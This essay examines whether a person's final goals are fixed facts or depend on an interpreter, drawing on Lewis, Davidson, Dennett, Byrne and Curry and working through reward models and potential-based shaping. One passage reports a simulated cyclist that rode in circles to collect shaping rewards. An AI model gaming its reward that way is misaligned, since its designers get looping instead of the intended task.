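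Lewis also relies less on what people say than Davidson does. He prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using Karl's life history and all his behaviour, with speech treated as just more behaviour, and then to assign meanings to Karl's words. When the overtime worker says that tickets are expensive, Lewis's interpreter would first have to explain why she made those sounds, and could not yet treat them as a report of her motives.

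Sometimes no reading will satisfy every constraint, and several compromises may be equally good. Lewis suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refused to believe that two readings could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ on what Karl wants. He wrote that anyone who proved this could happen would have proved that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no independent argument for it.

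### Reasonable in substance

J. Robert G. Williams defends a version of Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He distinguishes between being consistent and being reasonable in substance. A man who has seen a thousand green emeralds and expects the next one to be blue may be consistent if his other expectations are odd in matching ways, but he is still unreasonable because his evidence doesn't support his belief.

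Williams argues that consistency isn't enough to pick out the correct reading. Imagine a bubble around a woman, just large enough to contain everything that directly affects her senses and everything she directly moves. We would normally say that she has beliefs about Paris and wants her sister in Australia to be happy. On a rival reading, she believes that nothing exists outside the bubble, and she cares only about what happens inside it. When she telephones her sister, she just wants to hear certain sounds from the receiver. With enough adjustments, the rival reading can be consistent and fit everything she does.

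Williams's solution is that the correct reading makes a person as reasonable as possible in what they believe and want, as well as consistent. Nobody with an ordinary person's experience has good grounds for believing that the world stops a few feet away, so the bubble reading is wrong. Similarly, wanting one's sister to be happy makes much better sense of a telephone call than wanting to hear sounds from a receiver. This standard would also give an interpreter grounds to reject a reading on which people want the opposite of everything they pursue.

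### Mud, radios and Tuesdays

Some imaginary people seem to have final goals that no reasonable person would have, which makes them a good test of how much the principle of charity rules out.

In *Intention* (1957), the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not as a means to anything else. Anscombe thought a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he wants to have something of his own. If he could say nothing about what made it desirable, she thought, his claim to want it would make no sense.

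An interpreter could test these suggestions. If the man likes the smell of mud, he should turn down odourless mud. If he only wants a possession, a saucer of sand should do just as well. But suppose he always insists on mud, walks miles to fetch it and gets upset when it dries out. The interpreter could keep attributing an ordinary final goal to him only by adding a new false belief to explain each result, and these beliefs would soon be stranger than the wish for mud. Charity applies to beliefs as well as desires, so it would then favour the interpretation that he wants the mud for its own sake.

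In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every switched-off radio he sees. He doesn't do it to hear anything. Quinn argued that this tendency gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, and concluded that a want must be more than a tendency to act if it is to give anyone a reason.

We might therefore call the man's habit a tic and say that he doesn't want the radios on. That is convincing if his hand just jerks towards the switch, but less so if he buys batteries, borrows a ladder and talks his way into a neighbour's house to reach a radio. By Bennett's test, he then has the goal, because it unites actions that otherwise have little in common. How to apply charity is less clear, because if we deny that he wants the radios on, we avoid attributing a pointless desire to him but leave him with no reason for these actions.

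In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit stipulated that the man has no false beliefs about this. He knows how much it will hurt and that he is the one who will suffer.

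An interpretationist may not be entitled to that stipulation. On her view, the man's beliefs also depend on the best reading, and charity might favour a reading on which he wants to avoid all pain but falsely believes that pain on Tuesday won't hurt. But suppose he also warns his family that he will be screaming on Tuesday, and advises a friend with ordinary concerns to choose Wednesday. What he says and does would then make no sense if he held the false belief, and an odd final goal would explain it better.

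So an interpreter who follows charity can usually still attribute a strange final goal, but needs more evidence to do so. Lewis said something similar in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), where he described charity as a set of presumptions that evidence can defeat. One presumption favours attributing a basic desire for a long life over attributing a basic desire for a long life if one wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if one was.

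That example also shows how charity can do more than require evidence for an interpretation. Suppose that Karl was born on a Wednesday and knows it. Both desires would lead him to look after his health in the same way. Suppose also that everything he would say or do fits both readings, including his answer if we asked what he would want if he turned out to have been born on a Monday. An interpreter applying charity would then attribute the plain desire for long life to Karl, and for an interpretationist that makes it his actual goal. A realist could object that Karl might still have the stranger goal.

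Charity also rules out strangeness on a large enough scale. Davidson holds that if we could not, even in principle, understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values, it would not have thoughts in our sense of the word. A man can want mud if he is otherwise fairly like us, but if all his desires were that strange, we would lose our grounds for saying what any of them was about.

Lewis later found another way someone could have a desire that makes little sense for him to have. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, argues that we should look for the best scheme for interpreting Karl's kind, normally human beings, and then apply it to Karl. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. If a certain circuit state stores a particular number in other calculators of the same model, it stores that number in the faulty one too, even though it no longer has its usual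 effects. Likewise, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that counts as wanting fame in most people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. This is harder to apply to the mud, since hardly anybody else wants mud for its own sake, and there may be no normal case to compare.

### Whose standard?

Suppose one interpreter comes from a society where everyone admires hoarding, and another from a monastery. The first sees nothing odd in wanting money for itself, so she stops asking "Why?" once she learns that the overtime worker wants money. The monk thinks that even music needs some further purpose. If each goes by what seems reasonable to them, they may attribute different final goals to the worker.

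Lewis anticipated the complaint that his principle of charity relies on our own opinion of what Karl ought to want. He replied by asking whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold. This is a fair answer to someone deciding how to interpret Karl. But Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl wants something, and it would be surprising if our opinions helped to make it true.

Lewis has a better answer in his account of common sense. The platitudes that define "desire" belong to everyone who uses the word, so no single interpreter can change them. If Martians interpreted Karl by very different standards of reasonableness, they would be attributing something other than desires. If our own standards changed enough, we would mean something different by "desire", but what Karl wants, in our present sense, would stay the same. On this view the standard is a shared human practice,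 and both the hoarder and the monk can be wrong by that standard.

However, the practice may not be precise enough to settle every case. People in different times and places have disagreed about whether money, honour or chastity is worth wanting for itself. If the platitudes cover all of humanity, they may include little about such goals. If they are the platitudes of one society, it is not obvious why they should be the right standard for interpreting everyone else.

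Others reply that the standard is objective. Davidson thinks we could accuse interpreters of distorting other people's desires only if we had some other idea of what desires are really like. Since we have none, the best reading an interpreter can devise is as objectively correct as a reading can be. He also says that she does not choose her basic norms in any ordinary sense, because they guide her choices. He would add that the hoarder and the monk must already agree about a great deal, since they can understand each other. That is probably true, but they can still differ over a slight love of money.

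On Williams's view, the correct reading depends on what really is reasonable, whatever any interpreter or society thinks. This gives the hoarder and the monk a common standard even where their opinions differ. But the view requires facts about what is worth wanting, and many philosophers since Hume have doubted that such facts exist independently of what people want. Sharon Street, in a 2009 defence of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, argues that a person's reasons depend in the end on his own attitudes. If she is right, Williams's account may be circular, since what the man wants would depend on what is reasonable for him, which would depend on what he wants.

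Even if there are such facts, they may not decide the ordinary cases. An objective standard could count mud as a poor thing to want for its own sake and still allow many kinds of reasonable lives, some devoted to music and some to dahlias. Money is harder to classify. Perhaps it is never reasonable to want it for its own sake, but as Mill observed, many people do. Charity gives us a reason to start by assuming that the overtime worker wants money only for the concerts, but it would take much less evidence to change our minds about her than about the man with the saucer.

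## What it means for a goal to be observer-relative

The claim that a person's final goals are relative to the observer can mean several things. We might make this claim about the overtime worker if the hoarder and the monk disagree about whether she loves money, but on most of its meanings neither interpreter helps determine what she wants.

The American philosopher John Searle made the term "observer-relative" familiar. He contrasts observer-relative features of the world with intrinsic ones, which exist whether or not any conscious observer thinks about them. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* gives an electron's mass and charge as examples of intrinsic features. Being a five-dollar bill or a screwdriver is an observer-relative feature, because it depends on what people believe, want and intend.

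People can be wrong about observer-relative features. A shopkeeper can't make a forged bill genuine by deciding to accept it, and a genuine five-dollar bill that has slipped behind a sofa is worth five dollars even when nobody is thinking about it. Searle thought that people's beliefs and desires are intrinsic, unlike the "thirst" we attribute to a dry lawn. An interpretationist may think a person's goals are more like the bill's value, but would then have to explain how they depend on observers.

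### Five claims

Someone who calls a final goal observer-relative may be making any of five claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination | The evidence at hand does not decide between two readings of a person. | Could more evidence show that one reading is wrong? |
| Indeterminacy | No fact of any kind decides between the readings. | Would the question stay open for someone who knew every other fact? |
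| Dependence on an ideal interpreter's judgement | A person has a goal if and only if a perfect interpreter would say so. | Could all actual interpreters be wrong because a perfect one would disagree with them? |
| Dependence on an interpreter's interests | Which reading is correct varies with what the interpreter cares about. | Could the right answer change because the interpreter's concerns changed, while the person stayed the same? |
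| Convention | Interpreters may adopt either reading, and the person has the goals that the adopted reading assigns. | Could interpreters switch readings without correcting a mistake? |

Evidence often underdetermines a person's goals. Friends who have seen only the worker's shifts and her concert tickets can't tell whether she also loves money. There may still be a fact about whether she does, just as there is a fact about what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, even though the evidence is presumably lost.

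Indeterminacy goes further, but it doesn't give the interpreter a choice either. Byrne considers two physically identical people in identical surroundings, where the facts leave open whether they hold a certain belief. He argues that an interpreter should say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have the belief, and should not attribute it to only one of them. Likewise, if it is indeterminate whether the overtime worker loves money, an interpreter who says that the worker does is claiming more than the facts support.

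A goal can depend on an ideal interpreter's judgement without being a matter of choice. Byrne points out that accounts of this kind need not be relativistic, and uses his Impartial Observer to show why. If we define the Observer as an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if we had made quite different moral judgements. Likewise, if everybody had grown up admiring hoarders, the truth about the worker would still be whatever an idealised version of actual human beings would say about her.

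The facts can match a judge's opinions perfectly without depending on them. In *Intention and Judgment-Dependence*, Hossein Khani describes Crispin Wright's distinction between two explanations of such a match. The judge's best opinions may determine the facts, or they may only track them, as a perfect thermometer tracks the temperature. In Wright's own account of intention, the judge is the person who has the intention. Hossein Khani argues that Davidson was closer to this view than to the one Byrne attributes to him.

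Dependence on interests is similar to dependence on convention, but the two differ. Whether a knife is sharp enough depends on whether we want to slice bread or perform surgery. Once we have a purpose, though, we can't choose whether the knife is sharp enough for it, and we choose few of our purposes.

### Temperature scales and Ella

Davidson uses a comparison with temperature scales to argue that two equally good interpretations cast no doubt on the reality of what they describe. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, but this doesn't make temperature unreal. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson says that one person's sentences can likewise capture another person's thoughts in different ways without making those thoughts unreal.

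Davidson's mountain climber shows how this could work for wants. The climber valued an easy climb with a view at 1, a hard climb at 1/2 and an easy climb without a view at 0. If we multiply each value by 180 and add 32, they become 212, 122 and 32. An even chance of a view from the easy mountain is worth as much as the hard climb on both scales, 1/2 on the old one and 122 on the new one. All his other choices also stay the same. So the hard climb's value of 1/2 is a convention, but his preference for the easy climb with the view is not.

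If two readings of the overtime worker are related like the two temperature scales, there must be a rule for converting each claim in one into a claim in the other. If the rule leaves claims about final goals unchanged, both readings agree about whether she wants money for its own sake. If it instead converts "she wants money for its own sake" into "she wants money for the music", the two sentences describe the same state of affairs. Either way, the readings don't disagree about her final goals, so choosing between them would matter no more than choosing a temperature scale.

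Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, and uses the example of Ella to show why. Brown and Jones have each interpreted her, and their interpretations broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but not on every point. Brown's interpretation implies that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't.

Suppose that Brown and Jones each make 1,000 predictions about Ella. They agree on 950, of which 900 are correct. They disagree on the other 50, and each is right about 25 of those, so both have 925 correct predictions. Dennett supposes that these 50 cases have no pattern that would let either of them improve. If the 25 that Brown got right were all about meals, Jones could copy Brown's method for meals and do better.

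If Ella kills herself, Brown wins that bet, but Dennett denies that this proves Brown's reading is better. Jones can treat the death as noise, just as Brown treats his own error as noise when he wrongly predicts whether Ella will order steak or lobster. Dennett admits that someone who studied Ella very closely in the last seconds would find evidence favouring Brown. But that observer would be using the design stance or the physical stance, and both readings deliberately ignore such details to make prediction manageable. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact makes one reading a description of Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them is "up to the observer".

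Dennett does not think every reading remains tenable in this way. An interpreter who insisted that Ella didn't want to die might claim that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, but would then have to attribute another odd belief to her to explain the mistake. He regards a reading that needs such a defence as simply wrong.

One might object that a count of correct predictions gives a death no more weight than a dinner order, though Ella's doctor would weigh them very differently. If missing a suicide is far worse than raising a false alarm, the doctor should act on Brown's reading even if it makes slightly fewer correct predictions overall, while a waiter has no such reason. But this gives the doctor a practical reason to use Brown's reading without providing evidence that it is true. Dennett would presumably reply that once two readings predict equally well, there is no further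 fact about which one is true.

If rival readings are like temperature scales, indeterminacy is nearly trivial, as Davidson thought, and interpreters who use different readings should expect the same behaviour. But if they are like the readings of Ella, the choice between them affects what an interpreter expects and does, for example whether a friend stays with Ella that night.

However, a tie like the one over Ella is harder to establish than it may seem, because two interpretations that fit everything a person has done so far can still lead to different predictions. Suppose one interpreter thinks the overtime worker loves money and expects her to keep taking extra shifts after the concert hall closes, while another expects her to stop. If the hall closes and she stops, the first interpreter was wrong, and the two interpretations are still tied only if the first does better than the second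 elsewhere.

In a footnote, Dennett also describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which computation it is carrying out, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks nothing settles which machine it really is. Similarly, two interpreters might both predict that the worker will check her bank balance on Sunday, while one thinks she is enjoying something she wants for its own sake and the other thinks it is a pointless habit. If they agreed about everything else she would do, no bet could decide between them. Yet unlike people who use different temperature scales, they seem to contradict each other.

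### Objections to the ideal interpreter

Byrne calls Dennett's ideal interpreter the Homely Interpreter, because she uses the methods ordinary people use on each other. Davidson's is a Radical Interpreter, who works from records of which sentences a speaker accepts in which circumstances. Byrne argues that both would miss some of people's beliefs.

In one of his examples, a believer gives off rays that confuse any Homely Interpreter who comes near. We can't ask what she would say if he gave off no rays, because in his world it is a law of nature that certain beliefs produce them, so without the rays he would have different beliefs. In another example, a man with astonishing senses believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter began to observe him, he would notice and change his mind, so she could never discover his belief. The same could happen with final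 goals. A woman might love dancing for its own sake but lose all desire to dance when anyone watches.

Byrne argues that if a defender restricted the claim to people whom an interpreter is actually observing, it would not cover anyone else and would still be false of the man with the rays. He grants that these cases don't affect the Radical Interpreter, who can work from a written record without going near the person.

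In Byrne's next, much more ordinary example, someone walking alone in a forest sees a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of having seen it, and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. The walker clearly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, since anyone who had met him just afterwards and asked about rabbits could have learned of it. But an interpreter who knows only what he actually did would have no reason to attribute the belief to him. She also needs to know what he would have done in other situations. Byrne objects that real interpreters don't know nearly this much, so we can't defend the view by saying that the ideal interpreter is just a better version of them.

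Byrne also considers a weaker view, on which an ideal interpreter might miss some beliefs but would never attribute one that the person lacks. Suppose a man looks at a cup, says it is there and reaches for it. He may secretly think somebody is fooling him with an illusion, and be playing along. To rule this out, the interpreter again needs to know what he would do in other situations.

Byrne's remaining objection is that many beliefs show only in what people say, so the interpreter has to understand the person's language. If we give her this knowledge, we give her some of the facts about the person's beliefs that she was supposed to discover. If we don't, nothing guarantees that an idealised English speaker could learn Chinese by everyday methods. A Radical Interpreter is better equipped to learn a language, but Byrne finds no good argument that she must succeed. Even if she could learn a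 language from most of its speakers, she might not learn it from one who hardly talks.

The best reply to these objections is to keep the standard for a correct reading and drop the imaginary person who applies it. On an account like Lewis's, the man with the rays raises no special problem, because nobody has to approach him. The walker's belief can depend on what he would have said about rabbits, and the quiet speaker's beliefs can depend on what he would say if pressed. Byrne says that Lewis does not hold the view Byrne is attacking, and that the objections leave open whether facts about people's minds depend on how they are disposed to behave.

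Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, gives a reason not to limit the evidence to what an ordinary interpreter could know. Bees can see ultraviolet light, which people can't. Suppose there were creatures very like us but with the eyes of bees. We would need optics to discover their beliefs about ultraviolet colours, but it would be absurd to deny for that reason that they had such beliefs. Ball sees no principled way to let the interpreter use optics but exclude any other fact.

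Another reply keeps ordinary interpreters but allows them to be wrong. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, holds that what someone believes depends on an interpreter's model of what people with that belief are like, and not on the interpreter's judgement about who fits the model. In Curry's example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia, and she concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. But on Nadia's own model, people who think so also refuse burgers when they are alone, and George doesn't, so her conclusion is wrong by her own standard.

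Curry's reply therefore allows for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't settle what to say when two interpreters correctly apply different models.

### Colours and lions

Curry (2021) argues in *How Beliefs are like Colors* that two interpreters who disagree can both be right. He compares beliefs to the colours we see. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour to one person, and one surface can look different to different people. In the famous online photograph known as "The Dress", about 60 per cent of people see white and gold stripes, while about 30 per cent see blue and black. Curry thinks the dress in the photograph really is white and gold for some people and blue and black for others. He also compares colour to being nutritious, since wood is nutritious for termites but not for people.

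Curry argues that beliefs resemble colours because people with very different inner workings can share the same belief. A barista, a customer and the customer's three-year-old son may all believe there is hot coffee in a mug. The barista knows the beans and the exact temperature, while the boy calls every drinking vessel a mug and has only a rough idea of heat. An interpreter can truthfully attribute the same belief to all three because their behaviour fits the same model well enough.

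In Curry's modified version of the Ella example, Brown and Jones know everything about how she is disposed to act, think and feel. Brown generally takes people at their word, so when Ella says she wants to die, Brown concludes that she believes she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, and interprets Ella as confused about what she believes. Curry stipulates that both predict people's behaviour equally well. He concludes that Ella believes one thing relative to Brown and another relative to Jones, whereas Dennett would say that what she believes is indeterminate.

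This example is less convincing than The Dress. Nobody thinks a person who sees white and gold has made an error in reasoning, but Jones seems to have a bad theory of evolution. Curry replies that human colour vision is flawed too, and that the colours we see still depend on how it works. But Jones could give up the theory after reading a better book on evolution, and would then say the earlier view of Ella was wrong. People who learn why others see blue and black don't usually decide that they were wrong to see white and gold.

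Even if Curry is right about belief and the same is true of final goals, final goals would not be conventional. Colours can depend on observers without observers choosing them. Only about one person in a hundred reports being able to see The Dress both ways, and some of them can't switch at will. Interpreting people leaves more room for choice than seeing colours, however, since, as Curry notes, models of belief vary more between cultures than colour vision does, and people can invent new models while interpreting someone.

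Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, so interpretationists should accept that what someone believes can vary between interpreters. Mölder (2018) accepts less variation in *Mind Re-ascribed*. He holds that someone has a belief or desire if attributing it fits the available evidence well and would need no revision. He sets this standard because ordinary people can meet it, whereas they could match an ideal interpreter only by luck. He thinks the correctness of an attribution depends on a community's everyday psychology, so people who explain behaviour by states of the soul might correctly attribute such states by their own standards. But he doesn't regard every everyday psychology as equally good, because he prefers whichever one allows the most attributions to meet his test.

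Ball argues that we should not make the contents of someone's mind depend on the interpreter's interests. Interests do affect how we classify things. The linguist Noam Chomsky observed that we call what is in the sea "water" but don't call a cup of tea "water", though the sea contains far more of other substances. Ludwig Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. Ball thinks this is mainly because lions have different interests from ours. If so, a correct interpretation of a lion should respect the lion's interests, not those of the human studying him.

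This seems right about the lion, and it counts against using the hoarder's enthusiasm for money to determine what the overtime worker wants. But it helps less when the dispute is about final goals, because someone's final goals are a large part of their interests. We can't use the worker's interests to settle whether she loves money unless we already know whether money is one of them.

Ball gives a role to the interpreter's interests, following the philosopher John Hawthorne. Anyone who cares whether it is raining trivially also cares whether it is true that it is raining. All agents therefore have some interest in truth, which can guide interpretation without making it relative to anyone in particular. But the hoarder and the monk share this interest too, so it won't decide between them.

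### The argument for convention

We can now state the argument that final goals are partly conventional:

1. A person has a final goal if and only if the best reading of that person assigns it.
2. For some people, several readings tie for best.
3. Some of the tied readings differ over final goals.
4. Only the interpreter's purposes choose among them.

Therefore, some people's final goals are partly the interpreter's choice.

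This argument has a gap, because Premise 1 mentions the best reading, and when several readings tie there is no single best one. In the spirit of Byrne's advice about the identical pair, we could say that a person definitely has a goal if all the tied readings assign it, definitely lacks it if none do, and that otherwise it is indeterminate whether they have it. The interpreter would then choose only which reading to use, much as the doctor chose Brown's. To get the conclusion, we have to add that a person has a goal *for an interpreter* when the interpreter selects a tied reading that assigns it. Someone who agrees with Curry might accept this addition, but it needs its own defence.

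Premise 1 applies the constitutive version of interpretationism to final goals. An experiment could hardly prove it, but convincing examples could count against it. We might be sure that someone has a final goal that the best interpretation leaves out. We might also be sure that a body has no goals even though an interpretation makes excellent sense of its behaviour, as some philosophers say of Christopher Peacocke's imaginary body controlled by a computer on Mars. If brain research found that wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means involved separate mechanisms, and that these sometimes conflicted with the best interpretation, many people would judge a person's final goals by the mechanisms instead.

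Premise 2 requires two readings that remain tied when we consider everything the person would do, not only what they have done so far, and when we apply every legitimate standard for a good reading, including charity. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes ties more plausible if the only standards are simplicity and fit with behaviour, but it doesn't show that the readings would still be tied once we apply charity. A critic could refute a supposed tie by describing a situation in which one reading does worse and never makes up for it.

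Premise 3 could be false even if ties are common. Brown and Jones disagree about a decision, but they might agree about everything Ella wants for its own sake. To support the premise, we would need a pair of readings that remain tied after we have tried to separate ends from means. For example, we could give the overtime worker free concert tickets for life and see whether she kept taking the extra shifts. If she did, and had no other use for the money, the reading on which she loves money would be the better one.

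Premise 4 is false if something else can break the ties, such as a shared human practice of interpretation, an objective standard of reasonableness or a fact about the person's brain. We might test it by giving the same evidence to interpreters with different purposes, say a doctor, an employer and a friend. If they disagreed at first but agreed after discussion, that would suggest they shared a standard. If they kept disagreeing, that would give the premise some support, though one of them might just be stubborn or mistaken.

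Even if purposes decide between equally good interpretations, they may not be the purposes of individual interpreters. Dennett says that the choice between a simple pattern and a more accurate one depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can spare, but that evolution and culture have usually made this choice for us. A person's final goals might then depend on what has been useful to human beings in general, leaving individual interpreters little to choose.

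The interpreter's purposes are also goals, so by premise 1 they depend on the best reading of the interpreter. Williams finds a "morass of circularities" in any such account of what people believe and want. Ball, drawing on the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, replies that we can interpret the interpreter in the same way as anyone else, and that ultimately there are only patterns of behaviour. That may answer the charge of circularity, but it leaves a difficulty for premise 4. If the hoarder can be read equally well as ultimately wanting money or as ultimately wanting the respect it brings him, it may be indeterminate which purpose he has when he interprets the overtime worker.

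## Telling ends from means by what people do

Premise 3 of the argument for convention is that some readings tie for best yet differ over final goals. The most promising examples are pairs of readings that differ over whether someone wants a thing for its own sake or only as a means, as the hoarder's and the monk's readings of the overtime worker might. If we can always use people's behaviour to choose between such readings, these examples do not support premise 3.

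We can try to tell such readings apart by changing someone's belief that the means will lead to the end. For example, we could convince her that money will no longer get her the thing she wanted it for, and see whether she still pursues money. If she stops, she wanted it as a means. If she carries on, she may want money for its own sake, but she may also have another use for it or be acting from habit.

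A single test examines only one link in a chain of instrumental goals, though, so it may not show where the chain ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that such a chain must end in a final goal unless it is circular or infinite. If the overtime worker loses interest in money when the concerts stop, we still don't know whether she wants music for its own sake or goes to concerts to meet people. We would need another test, such as offering her a concert seat in an otherwise empty hall.

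Everyday choices rarely break the link for us. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, points out that a person choosing between two cars may be thinking about how well each will age. An observer can't tell from the choice how much it owes to reward now and how much to reward she expects later. (A machine that confuses the two can do serious harm.)

### The overtime worker in numbers

A small model makes the test exact. The worker starts at home, where she can either rest, for a reward of 0.5, or work and earn some money. Once she has the money, she can go to a concert, for a reward of 1, or keep the money, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

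On Reading A, she is far-sighted and wants music. Working has no reward of its own, but it leads to a concert one step later, so from home it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. That is more than the 0.5 she would get from resting, so she works and then goes to the concert.

On Reading B, she is short-sighted and considers only the reward of her next action. Working has a reward of 0.9 in itself. She works because 0.9 is more than 0.5, and once she has the money she goes to the concert because 1 is more than 0. Her choices are the same as on Reading A, so we could not find out which reading is right by watching her, however long we watched.

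Now suppose every concert is cancelled for good, and she knows it. On Reading A, working leads only to money she has to keep, so it is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and she rests. On Reading B, working still has a reward of 0.9, so she works. The readings therefore differ about a matter of fact, and watching her for a single evening could show that one of them is wrong.

We can also draw the wrong conclusion from a single evening. Suppose she is far-sighted and loves music, but also has a slight love of money, so that keeping it has a reward of 0.2. While there are concerts, she behaves just as she does on Reading A. Without concerts, working is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is still less than the 0.5 she gets from resting, so she rests. We would wrongly conclude that she doesn't value money in itself. To detect that she does, we would have to make resting less attractive too. If the neighbours' drilling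 reduced the reward of an evening at home to 0.1, she would go to work, since 0.18 is more than 0.1, whereas on Reading A she would stay at home despite the noise.

### Moving the reward around

Some readings still fit the worker's behavior equally well after this test. On Reading C, the worker is far-sighted, as on Reading A, but the rewards are in different places.

| Reading | How she plans | Rest | Work | Concert | Keep the money |
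|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Far-sighted | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Short-sighted | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Far-sighted | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

A far-sighted person chooses the course of action with the highest total reward. Under Reading C, working and then going to a concert gives her 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, working and then keeping the money gives her 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, and resting gives her 0.5. Reading A gives each course of action the same total as Reading C does, so on both readings she works while there are concerts and rests when there are none. She therefore doesn't act like a miser, even though Reading C gives her a large reward for earning money and none for hearing music.

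Engineers have a general method for constructing readings like C. A machine that learns by trial and error may take a long time to reach its first reward, so they often add smaller rewards along the way to guide it, which they call *reward shaping*. This can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

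Klassen explains the problem with a simpler example. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal, and the engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If future points are not discounted, it does best to do this forever. The engineer can prevent this by also subtracting 3 points for every step back, so that the cyclist loses 2 on each round trip.

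Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The engineer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When an action takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′, the engineer adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward, where γ is the discount. Ng and his co-authors proved that this never changes which policies are best, whatever potentials the engineer chooses.

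This is because most of the extra rewards cancel when added up. Over two steps, from *s*₀ to *s*₁ to *s*₂, the first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), which is multiplied by the discount γ because it comes a step later. The two terms containing Φ(*s*₁) cancel, as do the terms for every other intermediate state on a longer path. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The total reward for every course of action from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly best policy remains nearly best.

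This recipe turns Reading A into Reading C if we give the state of having the money a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Working takes her into that state, which adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward for working. Going to a concert and keeping the money both end the evening and take her out of that state, which subtracts 1 from the reward for each. The bonus is for getting the money, so if her employer stopped paying her, working would have no reward on Reading C, just as it has none on Reading A.

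The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues found that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, can alter which policy is best, unless we know more about the environment. Suppose we add 0.9 to Reading A for earning money and never take it back. Working and keeping the money is then worth 0.9, so she works even when there are no concerts. Rewarding a person for money makes it an end, unless she later loses that reward, in which case money remains a means.

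So Readings A and B differ in fact, but Readings A and C differ only in where they record the reward. On Reading C, as on Reading A, she would give up the money as soon as it stopped leading to concerts, although anyone who took her final goals straight from the table might say that Reading C has her wanting money for its own sake and caring nothing for music. We can also use the potential to convert either set of rewards into the other, as we convert Fahrenheit into Celsius. Readings A and C therefore don't support premise 3.

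Mill would probably disagree, since he thought that wanting something for itself was the same as finding it pleasant. If the rewards in the table measured pleasure, Reading C would imply that she enjoys payday and doesn't enjoy concerts, which is false if she comes home from concerts happy. But in the model, the rewards only determine what she chooses and don't describe her feelings.

We also have to recalculate the rewards in Reading C when her discount changes, because the recipe uses the discount. Suppose she becomes impatient and her discount falls to 0.4. On Reading A, a concert is now worth only 0.4 from home, so she rests. If we leave the rewards in Reading C as they were, working and going to a concert is still worth 0.9, so she works. If we recalculate, the bonus for earning money falls to 0.4 and the readings agree again. Someone who insisted that the old rewards were fixed facts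 about her would have a real rival to Reading A, and could be wrong about what she does when she is impatient.

Watching her learn would not tell Readings A and C apart for several common methods of learning, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates throughout as a learner with the original rewards and suitably different initial estimates of what each action will lead to. Under a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two learners apart by what they do. A young woman who seems to find money rewarding from her first payday may instead have expected from the start that it would lead to good things.

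### Habits in rats and people

Psychologists have used a version of the link-breaking test for more than forty years, mostly on rats, to find out whether an animal presses a lever to get food or just because it has learned to press. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, sets out two criteria proposed by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. An action is goal-directed if there is evidence that the agent knows the action leads to the outcome and evidence that it wants that outcome.

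*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to check. The experimenter can make the outcome less desirable without changing the link between response and outcome (*outcome devaluation*), or reverse that link so that responding prevents the outcome (*contingency degradation*). Cancelling the concerts is closer to outcome devaluation, since the worker can still earn money but can no longer do anything worthwhile with it.

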